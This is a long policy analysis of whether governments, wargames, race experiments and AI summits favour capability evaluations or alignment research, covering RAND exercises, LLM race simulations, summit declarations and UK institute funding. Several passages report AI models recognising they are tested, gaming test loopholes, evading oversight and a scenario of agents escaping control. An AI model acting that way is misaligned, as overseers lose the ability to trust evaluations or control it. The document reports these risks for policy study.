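Different concerns came up when RAND included players from outside government and used scenarios on other subjects. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026 that used either an Economic Crisis or a Business and Civil Society scenario. In nearly every game, players from government, business and civil society warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and that existing safety nets might not cope.

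The warning about jobs came up in nearly all the games, among mixed groups of players, so officials and executives may have been just as worried as people from civil society. An economic crisis also prompts people to talk about employment, just as a cyberattack prompts them to talk about attribution. The games show that people asked about AGI do not always talk about tests and rivals, but they provide much less evidence about who would answer differently.

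In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) combine observations from five exercises with interviews and a literature review. They propose that AI companies keep separate risk teams, give staff formal ways to escalate problems, and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Large customers, investors and insurers could reward companies that manage risk well. Employers, unions and community organisations could retrain workers and help the public find credible information about AI.

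Some of these proposals could indirectly increase demand for alignment research. A company that has to argue in a safety case that its model will not deceive users needs evidence, and current methods for obtaining it are imperfect. But Cibralic and colleagues focus on actions that are possible under existing laws and market conditions, which favours procedures over research with uncertain results. Their proposals on work and public trust also go beyond the security scenarios to consider how people would live through the change. These mainly aim to protect people from disruption, and a society could adopt all of them without deciding what it wanted from AI.

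### How much the crisis decides the answer

Participants' requests closely follow the scenario. They asked for attribution after a mysterious attack, disease surveillance after a virus, and independent tests when a developer controlled all the information. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the government is already considering military options and the shutdown of digital systems, and participants asked for better military deterrence and more precise shutdowns. They might have thought of both even if the scenario had not raised them first.

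Alignment research may be absent simply because it takes too long to help in a crisis. Suppose one programme could identify an attacker within a day, and another could halve the chance of AI agents escaping control, but only after five years. A committee that has to advise the president this week can use only the first.

That explanation is incomplete, because the participants in Robot Insurgency also asked for things that take years, such as backups for food and financial systems. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and other machines, many of which the United States may import. But nearly everything they asked for would help once the crisis had begun, whereas alignment research would make the crisis less likely. The exercise format may therefore disadvantage preventive work more than slow work.

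The exercises gave participants some opportunity to discuss prevention. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, RAND asked them how to prevent future attacks, but they did not yet know that the attacker was an uncontrolled AI. In some sessions the facilitator also asks the group to "backcast", or consider what someone could have done beforehand to avert the crisis. Smith and colleagues mention two runs with such discussions, and report that participants discussed how to install shutdown switches and what this would mean for security and civil rights. If participants focused on switches even when asked directly about prevention, the format of the exercises cannot fully explain that focus. Perhaps people who work in national security do not think of alignment research as something a government can order. However, two runs are very little evidence, and both began after the AI had escaped.

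A longer session would not necessarily help. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, is based on a full-day exercise held jointly with Canada's Privy Council Office. A full day gives players more time to think, but the committee in Robot Insurgency would still be facing an attack that happened the week before. A research programme would be worthwhile within the game only if the designers gave the players more years before the crisis.

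Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, criticises this way of thinking more broadly. AI companies have been rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, that they expect within six to twelve months. Lawson regards this as a script that American cybersecurity policy has followed for thirty years. In this script, disaster is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless the scenario frightens it into acting sooner. The media then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat.

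Part of Lawson's criticism of the companies' drills also applies to RAND, although RAND's stated aim is to prepare people for crises, not to predict them. RAND's researchers chose to simulate crises because they expect policy to come from them, so the exercises cannot be evidence that it does. Officials who rehearse only emergencies may also come away thinking that AI policy consists mostly of emergency powers and rapid analysis.

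Requests that recur in different scenarios are less likely to result from how any one scenario was written. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess AI systems whether they faced a Chinese programme, a swarm of rogue agents or a misused European model. These situations have little in common except that the people in charge did not understand the technology and mostly depended on companies that did. This is reasonable evidence that officials and security experts value such assessment, but weaker evidence that they value it more than alignment research, since people in almost any emergency want information first.

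Three researchers who worked on the published exercises, Joel Predd, Benjamin Boudreaux and Matt Chessen, have also written about the longer term. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), they and two co-authors argue that humanity needs an environment in which people and AI coexist and people keep meaningful control over their lives, and that rival powers must be stable enough for anyone to build it. Participants in the exercises might also have considered the longer term, but they had a different task.

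RAND could test how much the exercise's format affects participants' choices by making small changes. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with different options, and perhaps to give some participants the analysis tools that earlier groups wanted. They could also add an alignment research programme to the options, give every group a fixed budget, and start half the groups, chosen at random, five years before the attack. If the groups that started early still spent nearly everything on attribution and shutdowns, the short crisis would no longer be a good explanation for those priorities.

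## Race experiments with people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which two players race each other by repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. The simple rules make it easier to change one feature of the game and leave the rest alone. The payoffs are exact, so anyone can work out which choice has the highest payoff and compare it with what players do. The game may help to show whether racing makes people less careful, but it cannot show which research agenda they would drop first, because players choose only between more and less safety and cannot, for example, prefer capability evaluations to alignment research.

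### The rules of the race

Each player represents a company developing a technology. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round, the players also earn a small payoff in an experimental currency, which is 1 each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Within a single round, Unsafe therefore earns more whatever the other player chooses.

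The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average. The players never know in advance when it will end. The company that is further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and the two split it if they are level.

Choosing Unsafe can hurt a player only at the end of the race, and only if they win or tie. They may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. If the maximum is 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine has a 20% chance of losing everything. Fernández Domingos and Han used maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%.

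### What each choice pays

The calculation is simplest for players who make the same choice in every round. Two Safe players tie, so each expects half the prize of 100 plus nine rounds at 1, or 59. An Unsafe player always beats a Safe one and expects the full prize plus nine rounds at 2.4, or 121.6, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. The losing Safe player gets nine rounds at 0.6, or 5.4. Two Unsafe players tie, and each expects half the prize plus nine rounds at 2, or 68, again multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback.

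| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff at 10% maximum risk | Payoff at 60% | Payoff at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whether the rival plays Safe or Unsafe. Under these rules, two Unsafe players also do slightly better than two Safe ones.

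At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other. Against a Safe rival, Safe earns 59, while Unsafe earns 49 at 60% and 12 at 90%. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earns 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%, while Safe earns 5.4. Neither two Safe players nor two Unsafe players can gain by changing alone, although two Unsafe players would both gain by switching together. A player's best choice therefore depends on what they expect the rival to do.

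For constant strategies, this game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%, and none of the three versions falls in that range. People often describe AI races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, yet both end up worse off than if neither did.

Players can also change their choice from round to round, which makes constant caution hard to sustain. Suppose one player always chooses Safe, while the other opens with Unsafe and then copies the first player's last move. The second player stays half a step ahead for the whole race. If the race lasts nine rounds, the risk of a setback is only 10%, even at the 90% maximum. The second player can expect about 99, while the cautious player gets 8.6.

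When the risk is 90%, losing can have a higher expected payoff than winning. A player who starts with Safe and then copies an always-Unsafe rival stays half a step behind and has an expected payoff of 16.6, compared with about 12 for the winner, who faces the full risk. This follows from the rule that only winners suffer setbacks, which describes AI accidents poorly. A company in second place can also release a dangerous model, and many of the people it harms may have no part in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han deliberately left out harm to others to study private incentives.

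### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online studies. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more, with the race prize worth £2.

The researchers' main prediction, registered in advance, was that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no clear difference. On average, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. A separate gambling task, meant to measure each person's willingness to take risks, did not predict their choices in the race. One possible reason for the first result is that, under the game's payoffs, the best reply to a constant rival is the same at 60% as at 90%, so a player who thought mainly about the rival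 had little reason to act differently.

After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10% version, in which people chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The payoffs predict an increase, but more than a third of choices were still Safe, even though Unsafe was the better reply both to a rival who always chose Safe and to one who always chose Unsafe. The comparison is also weak because the 10% version ran later than the others and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The differences between the versions were no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other personal characteristics.

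The most interesting findings are exploratory, as the researchers looked for them after the main predictions had failed. People were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. In one version of the analysis, their odds of choosing it were more than twice as high. This response is sensible under the payoffs, and people often copy each other in similar games. However, in the form of analysis that the researchers had preregistered, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

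The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was only just significant and lost significance when the analysis left out each player's first move. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, by the study's estimates, somewhat more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, but this link was weak in the fullest analysis.

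A rival's last move and a player's position both depend on earlier events in the race, so these associations may not be causal. The experiment also cannot show how much competition reduces safety, because every participant had one rival and played under the same competitive rules. To measure that, researchers would need some people to play alone, perhaps by developing a technology towards a fixed target with the same payoffs and risks. The results do support the narrower claim that people who see a rival take risks may do the same, even if they have no particular taste for risk.

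### How language models played

If language models played the race as people do, researchers could test many more versions of it at little cost. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human participants. It is a follow-up by partly the same team, including Fernández Domingos and Han.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average. GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) chose it less often, while three Gemini models chose it more often, at rates from 73% to 83%. The model closest to the human average was GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%.

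Even that similarity was superficial, because the rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next but hardly helped to predict GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Unlike both, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the 10% maximum risk and almost never at 90%, which is the best strategy under the game's payoffs for a player who expects the rival to do the same. People also varied more among themselves than most models did. When the researchers grouped the games into eleven typical patterns, people's games appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

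A model may also produce a plausible series of moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and never made a mistake about the payoff from a single round. But it correctly updated the state of the race after a round only 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test. Larger and newer models may well follow the game much better, so the result mainly shows that a model can know the rules without being able to use them.

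Small changes in wording had large effects too. Qwen played the same race under several cover stories, and its rate of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. In some runs the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed the model's behaviour compared with an abstract description of the game when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. The model failed a comprehension test in this part of the study as well, so its moves may be weak evidence about strategy.

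In other models, changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played. The designer of a simulated race could therefore get almost any level of safety from some models by rewriting a sentence, and should be cautious about treating the result as a forecast of what a company will do.

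Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. Neither model's rate of Unsafe choices rose steadily as players were added. GPT-5-nano's rate went from 16% to 27% and back to 22%, and GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83% and 87%. This is weak evidence about whether more competition leads to less safety, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

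### Games with a single kind of safety

In this game, a company that tests whether its models can help people make bioweapons and a company that studies how to train honest models would both be choosing Safe. If competition made a company move its staff from honesty research to bioweapons testing, its choice in the game would still be Safe.

A more elaborate simulation, in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), has the same limit. Language models played six AI developers and divided their budgets each month between research and development, safety, and product work. In one example run, the share for safety ranged from about 10% to 44%. Even 10% is a substantial share for developers in a competitive market.

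The rules help to explain this result. Spending on safety made serious incidents less likely, and incidents drove customers away. In the example run, the market leader lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single month because of one critical incident. Safety therefore had a commercial return, whereas in the two-player race it reduces a company's speed and income in every round. So a simulated company may spend heavily on safety or neglect it because of what the designers assumed about customers.

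Safety is still one budget line in this simulation. Dave and colleagues also left out the internal capability tests that companies run before deciding whether to release a model. Those tests are central to the claim about evaluations. The researchers present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction of real markets.

In some games, players cannot choose to do safety research. *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) describes one in which four language models play the companies that developed them and compete for computing power, capital and influence. A company can buy chips, lobby its government or weaken a competitor's reputation, but it has no action for alignment research. A breakthrough in making AI understandable happens only if the designers schedule one. If the companies in such a game did no alignment research, we could not infer anything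 about their priorities from that.

### What happens when someone names an option

Players in an open-ended exercise can suggest actions that the designers did not list, so a missing option matters less than in a game with fixed actions. How much less depends on whether players think of the option themselves. An experiment with PolicyCast, which combines a collection of policy records with simulated actors, gives a rough idea of how much a missing option can matter for a language model.

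*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes PolicyCast, which was built from 1,260 AI policies and 711 published expert analyses. The policies are dated and include bills, regulations and national strategies. A language model receives information from before a decision and predicts whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether each group will gain or lose. The researchers compare these predictions with official records and later assessments. Elsewhere in the study, models play governments, companies and other actors that argue with each other and propose joint actions.

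For the experiment on options, Le and colleagues took 121 cases in which a simulated actor had accepted a partner's proposal. They returned the actor to the same situation and varied only what they told it. In one version, the actor received the partner's full pitch. In another, the instructions only named the proposed action as something the actor could do. In a third, the instructions did not mention the action. A second language model then judged whether the actor had adopted the action, without being told which version the actor had received.

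Actors adopted the action in 5.8% of cases when it was not mentioned, 35.5% after the full pitch, and 40.5% when it was merely named. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. The partner's arguments therefore added no detectable benefit, and nearly all of the effect seems to come from mentioning the action.

The size of the increase needs careful interpretation. The starting figure was bound to be low, because an actor that could do almost anything was unlikely to choose one particular action by itself. All 121 cases used proposals that an actor had accepted before, which makes them more attractive than the average proposal. The cases came from only 47 distinct proposals, and DeepSeek-V3 played every recipient. Even so, about six in ten actors did not take an action that the instructions named.

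Instructions had a similar effect on cooperation between rivals. In a simulation of the American export controls on advanced chips, the actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese participants. When the instructions asked them to include a partner from the opposing side, 37 of 72 coalitions did. Le and colleagues ran each version only once, but the contrast is large. The actors could readily propose cooperation when asked, so the first run alone does not show that rivalry had ruled it out.

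If human players respond at all similarly, the lists of options in role-played races and crisis exercises deserve more attention than they usually get. A ready-made project for testing models might have made evaluations more popular in Intelligence Rising. The list of options doesn't explain why players postponed alignment work there, since it already included safety technologies. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, a single line about alignment research might have been enough for some participants to recommend it.

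PolicyCast cannot confirm either guess, because its actors were language models rather than human officials. Naming an action in the text given to a model may make it more likely to write about that action without changing anything like its priorities. The simulated actors were also not especially good guides to real politics. When Le and colleagues asked for predictions of who would gain or lose from a policy, a single model considering all the groups together did better than separate models each playing one group.

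Unlike simulated actors, officials also get ideas from advisers, existing programmes and outside lobby groups, and they can return to a question the following week. A minister who overlooks alignment research in a two-hour exercise may hear about it from a scientist the next morning. A frontier company with its own alignment researchers is even less likely to overlook it, so a missing menu entry is a poor explanation if the company spends little on it.

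## Summit declarations and collections of policy documents

Governments decide for themselves what to propose when they negotiate a declaration, as they have at AI summits since 2023, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Many governments have to accept every sentence, so the wording shows what they could agree on in public. The money and staff that followed are better evidence of what they wanted.

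### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The signatories agreed that serious risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The remedies they named were evaluation metrics, safety testing tools, more expertise inside government, and scientific research on frontier AI safety. That research could include alignment work, but the declaration doesn't mention alignment again.

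A smaller group went further on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the summit's second day, records that the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recognised that governments and developers should work together on testing. China, which had signed the general declaration, was not in this group.

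The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced the most detailed safety promises of the series. The Australian government's version of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes an annex on safety science and a longer statement by ministers. The ministers accepted a growing role in promoting external evaluations of models that could pose severe risks, and they planned to work out thresholds above which a risk would count as severe. Their examples included a model that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and a model with the "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

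The word "propensity" shows that the ministers were interested in alignment evaluations as well as in what models can do. They also acknowledged the need to prevent misalignment, but their only example of a safeguard was the capacity for human oversight. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

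The emphasis changed at the Paris summit in February 2025. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes it as a summit about economic opportunity, where US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

A year later, both endorsed the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as did China and Russia. The text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its section on "secure and trusted AI" supports voluntary measures led by industry and recognises a shared collection of tools and benchmarks.

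| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Developers should test their models; governments will develop metrics and tools | Governments will promote external evaluations, share test data and seek risk thresholds | Praise for the earlier summits' safety work, no new testing plan | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Alignment | A source of risk, with no specific research plan | Misalignment is something to prevent, with no specific research plan | No mention | No mention |
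| National competition | No mention | No mention, but leaders promise to promote democratic values | No mention in the statement | No mention, but respect for national sovereignty |
| Hoped-for future | Wellbeing, peace and prosperity | Benefits that all countries share | Inclusive and sustainable AI | "Welfare for all" through wide access to AI |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers); not China | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | 89 countries and organisations at first, including the US, UK and China |
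| Money and institutions | Support for a research network; a mandate for an international scientific report | Plan for a network of safety institutes; safety commitments from 16 companies | Investment pledges of more than €100 billion | A reported $200 billion boost; several voluntary platforms |

None of the texts treats another country as a rival, but this reveals little about how much governments think about rivals, because a text that China and the United States are both meant to sign can hardly contain a plan for beating either of them. Governments discuss competition more openly elsewhere. Kraus quotes a 2025 NATO plan on the need to "win the technology adoption race", which accepts some risk in buying new technology in order to move faster. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* recounts that President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" seven months after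 the United States endorsed the New Delhi text.

The lists of signatories are more informative. China did not join the agreements with detailed plans for testing, but it did join the New Delhi declaration, which has none. This might mean that rivals can agree only on texts with little safety content. It might also reflect whom the hosts invited to which session, and four summits are too few to tell. Bletchley is a partial counterexample to the first explanation, since the United States and China both signed a text that described misalignment as a possible source of catastrophe.

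All four texts describe a good future, but in terms too general to count as a positive vision. This description takes up most of the New Delhi declaration.

### A fall in safety language is not a rise in evaluation language

The word "safety" appears 12 times in the body of the Bletchley Declaration, but neither "safety" nor "risk" appears in the New Delhi declaration. Kraus found the same change in the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. In 2023, the G7 produced a code of conduct that encouraged companies to invest in safety research and test whether their models could replicate themselves. In 2025, its leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that did not use the word "safety".

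As safety language declined in the summit texts, evaluation language did not increase, which it should have if governments had been replacing safety research with evaluations. The Bletchley declaration contains two references to evaluations and the Seoul texts contain three. The New Delhi declaration contains none, though it refers to benchmarks once. Leaders turned from safety and evaluations to growth, skills and access. This counts against the view that governments in a race favour evaluations, at least in what heads of government choose to put in public texts.

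These counts are crude because they treat a passing mention the same as a promise, and a government may drop a word because it has become politically awkward. Kraus notes that some American Republicans consider "AI safety" a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The trend may be less uniform than the examples suggest, since Kraus picked them to illustrate a retreat and lists exceptions, such as new state laws in the United States. Part of it predates the change of administration in Washington. France proposed extending the EU's AI law to general-purpose models in 2022 but opposed such rules about 18 months later, while the French company Mistral was trying to catch up with American firms.

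Four summits are also a small sample. A better count would require coding hundreds of laws and strategies for the risks and safety measures they cover. The PolicyCast collection, which Le and colleagues built for their simulations, is large enough, but it is coded for who gained or lost from a policy, not for whether the policy called for capability evaluations or alignment research.

PolicyCast's error checks show how difficult such a count would be. Two people labelled the same 90 pairs of organisations and policies as benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain. They agreed on 72% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.60, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both chose benefit or harm, they agreed 95% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether there was a clear effect at all. Coders would probably have the same problem deciding whether a vague phrase such as "safety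 research" includes alignment. Only 62 of the 1,260 policies are in languages other than English, so we would also learn little from a count about governments that legislate in other languages, such as Chinese.

### The network of institutes

Language about evaluation did increase in documents issued below the level of heads of government. The leaders in Seoul wanted a network of the technical bodies that several of them were setting up. Ten members, not including China, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

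*The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a mission statement published by the Government of Canada, sets out the founders' four areas of work: researching the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, developing common ways of testing it, agreeing on how to interpret the tests, and helping more countries take part. Alignment research could fall under the first area, but the founders did not single it out. The work "may include" joint testing exercises. According to Kraus, several institutes were working together on tests for AI threats by August 2025.

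In December 2025, Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names. The UK government confirmed the change a day later in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* and said that the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology. Britain became the network's coordinator. Adam Beaumont, the interim head of the British institute, said the focus would be on helping partners develop rigorous and practical tests.

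The network's work since then matches its new name. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guide to good practice, written for outside evaluators. The guide covers how to choose a benchmark that fits a test's purpose, keep settings and scoring the same so that two evaluators can compare results, draw out the best performance a model is capable of, keep records, and find errors.

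Individual members have also published advice. Singapore's institute explained how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to start from the decision that a test is meant to inform. The network's next subject is testing AI agents. None of this work is about making a model behave better, though evaluators could use much of the advice to test for deception as well as dangerous abilities.

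The network's new name describes what its members were already doing, so it doesn't mean the network gave up alignment research for measurement. In *The AI Safety Institute Network*, an early comparison of the members, the Centre for Future Generations had found them mostly evaluating frontier models, writing codes of practice and standards, and coordinating policy. Measurement also suits a network because two institutes that test the same model need a common method to compare results, whereas two teams can study different training methods without agreeing on one. A member could therefore do all its alignment research at home and still want the network to work only on tests.

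### What researchers asked for

The experts who advise governments want good evaluations too, but have become less confident in them. The Bletchley summit asked for a regular scientific assessment, and the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. The published list of these countries and organisations includes China but not the United States.

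Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but some of their findings bear directly on what governments chose to do. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues add that fast development can create pressure to put speed before risk management.

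*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The model often remarked that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that the results could not be reliable evidence of whether it was aligned. The Consensus calls for tests with fewer clues that they are tests. These might help, but more testing of the same kind adds little if a model can behave well only while someone is watching.

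The contributors therefore want work on alignment and control alongside evaluations. They divide the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures. Developing trustworthy systems includes specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying that it does. The contributors also want ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems, and to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable. Evaluations still come up in most of the policy areas they discuss, from cyberattacks to the mental health of users, so their agenda differs from that of the governments' network mainly in being broader.

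The contributors to this agreement include staff of rival companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They argue that much safety research is an "area of mutual interest", which competitors can share with little disadvantage, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. They also propose research on hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a promise without revealing secrets. This technical work would serve a cooperative strategy towards rivals.

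The argument from mutual interest works better for some research than for other research. A method for detecting bioweapons knowledge in a model gives its inventor little advantage, so the inventor has little reason to hide it. A method for making agents reliable could be worth a great deal, because the contributors regard unreliability as one of the main obstacles to selling agents. A company would therefore gladly pay for that work but be reluctant to share it.

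The contributors also say that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and they call for more public and private funding for safety research. Many of them do this research and would benefit from the funding. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drew on earlier agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK institute, and people who had already chosen to work on these problems were likely to consider them important.

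### What was paid for

Some of the safety commitments led to staff and institutions for evaluation and the assessment of evidence. The scientific report that the Bletchley governments wanted has appeared twice, and the second edition lists nine people at the UK institute in its secretariat. The United States, Japan and Singapore set up institutes between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the network that the Seoul leaders proposed opened six months after their summit. The promised common testing guidelines took longer, and the first guide appeared in 2026.

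The largest sum for safety predates the summits. The UK government advertised its institute's £100 million of initial funding during the Seoul summit, but Kraus points out that Britain had announced the money in early 2023, several months before the Bletchley summit, for a task force that later became the institute. The declaration may have helped to protect that budget.

The Seoul plan for risk thresholds has made less progress. The UK government presented it as one of the summit's main results in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and the ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Two years after Seoul, the Singapore contributors still listed agreed thresholds among the needs common to every area. Companies did more on their own. Sixteen of them promised in Seoul to set thresholds with input from governments, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies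 that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025.

None of the four declarations set aside money for alignment research. Britain's grants for it come from its national institute. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the boost to AI from that summit at $200 billion, more than a thousand times the British institute's initial funding. The figures show what hosts were keen to announce by 2026, but they measure different things, since investment announcements at a summit may include private money and projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

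The next summit takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland wants it to focus on how all countries, including developing ones, can take part in AI, and on connecting rules with science and practical uses, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss government has chosen Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out its plans. It has budgeted almost 6 million francs for organising the summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

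## The UK AI Security Institute and its alignment grants

Britain coordinates the network of national institutes, whose joint work is almost entirely about measurement. Its own institute also tests models, but since 2025 it has run a fund for alignment research too. The fund receives money from other governments, charities and some of the companies whose models the institute tests. Britain is therefore a good case for comparing one government's support for evaluations with its support for alignment research, although it publishes only some of the figures.

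### From task force to security institute

The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these involve people misusing AI, whereas alignment research is mainly about systems that go wrong without anyone intending it. The government also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

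Ministers presented the change as part of a plan for growth. Their written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), begins with a plan to build a large cluster of AI companies and adds that none of this is possible unless Britain can reduce the risks.

The institute's mission changed less than its new name suggests. In July 2025 a junior minister, Feryal Clark, described its work as researching the risks of advanced AI and their possible effects, and developing ways to reduce them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). That description is broad enough to include both alignment and bioweapons. Three weeks later, when the government launched its alignment fund, Kyle said that making AI behave as people want had been central to the institute's work from the start. The launch gave him a reason to emphasise alignment, but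 the institute was clearly still interested in it after the renaming.

In July 2026 the government said that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly.

### One budget line and a hundred technical staff

Until then the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans, DSIT (2025) allocated it £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the next four, enough to "maintain current operations". A flat budget buys less each year as prices rise, so the department was not planning for the institute to grow.

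That changed in October 2026, when the government promised an additional £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give a period for this money. If it covers the same four years, it raises the total by half, from £240 million to £360 million. The Treasury says the money is for research, technical standards and testing new AI systems, and does not mention alignment. The same package includes £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyberdefence programmes. Most of the new security money therefore goes to these defences rather than to evaluations or alignment research.

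The institute employs more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). The government has not published how the institute divides its staff or budget among capability evaluation, safeguards (measures that stop people from misusing a model), alignment and societal effects. Two rough proxies for this breakdown support opposite conclusions.

What officials choose to report is one indication of their priorities. In the annual report, DSIT's most senior civil servant credits the institute with testing more than 30 advanced models, reaching access agreements with the major developers, publishing a report on AI trends, and building Inspect, a software platform for evaluations. The Alignment Project is missing from this summary, even though the institute launched it and announced the first grants during the year the report covers.

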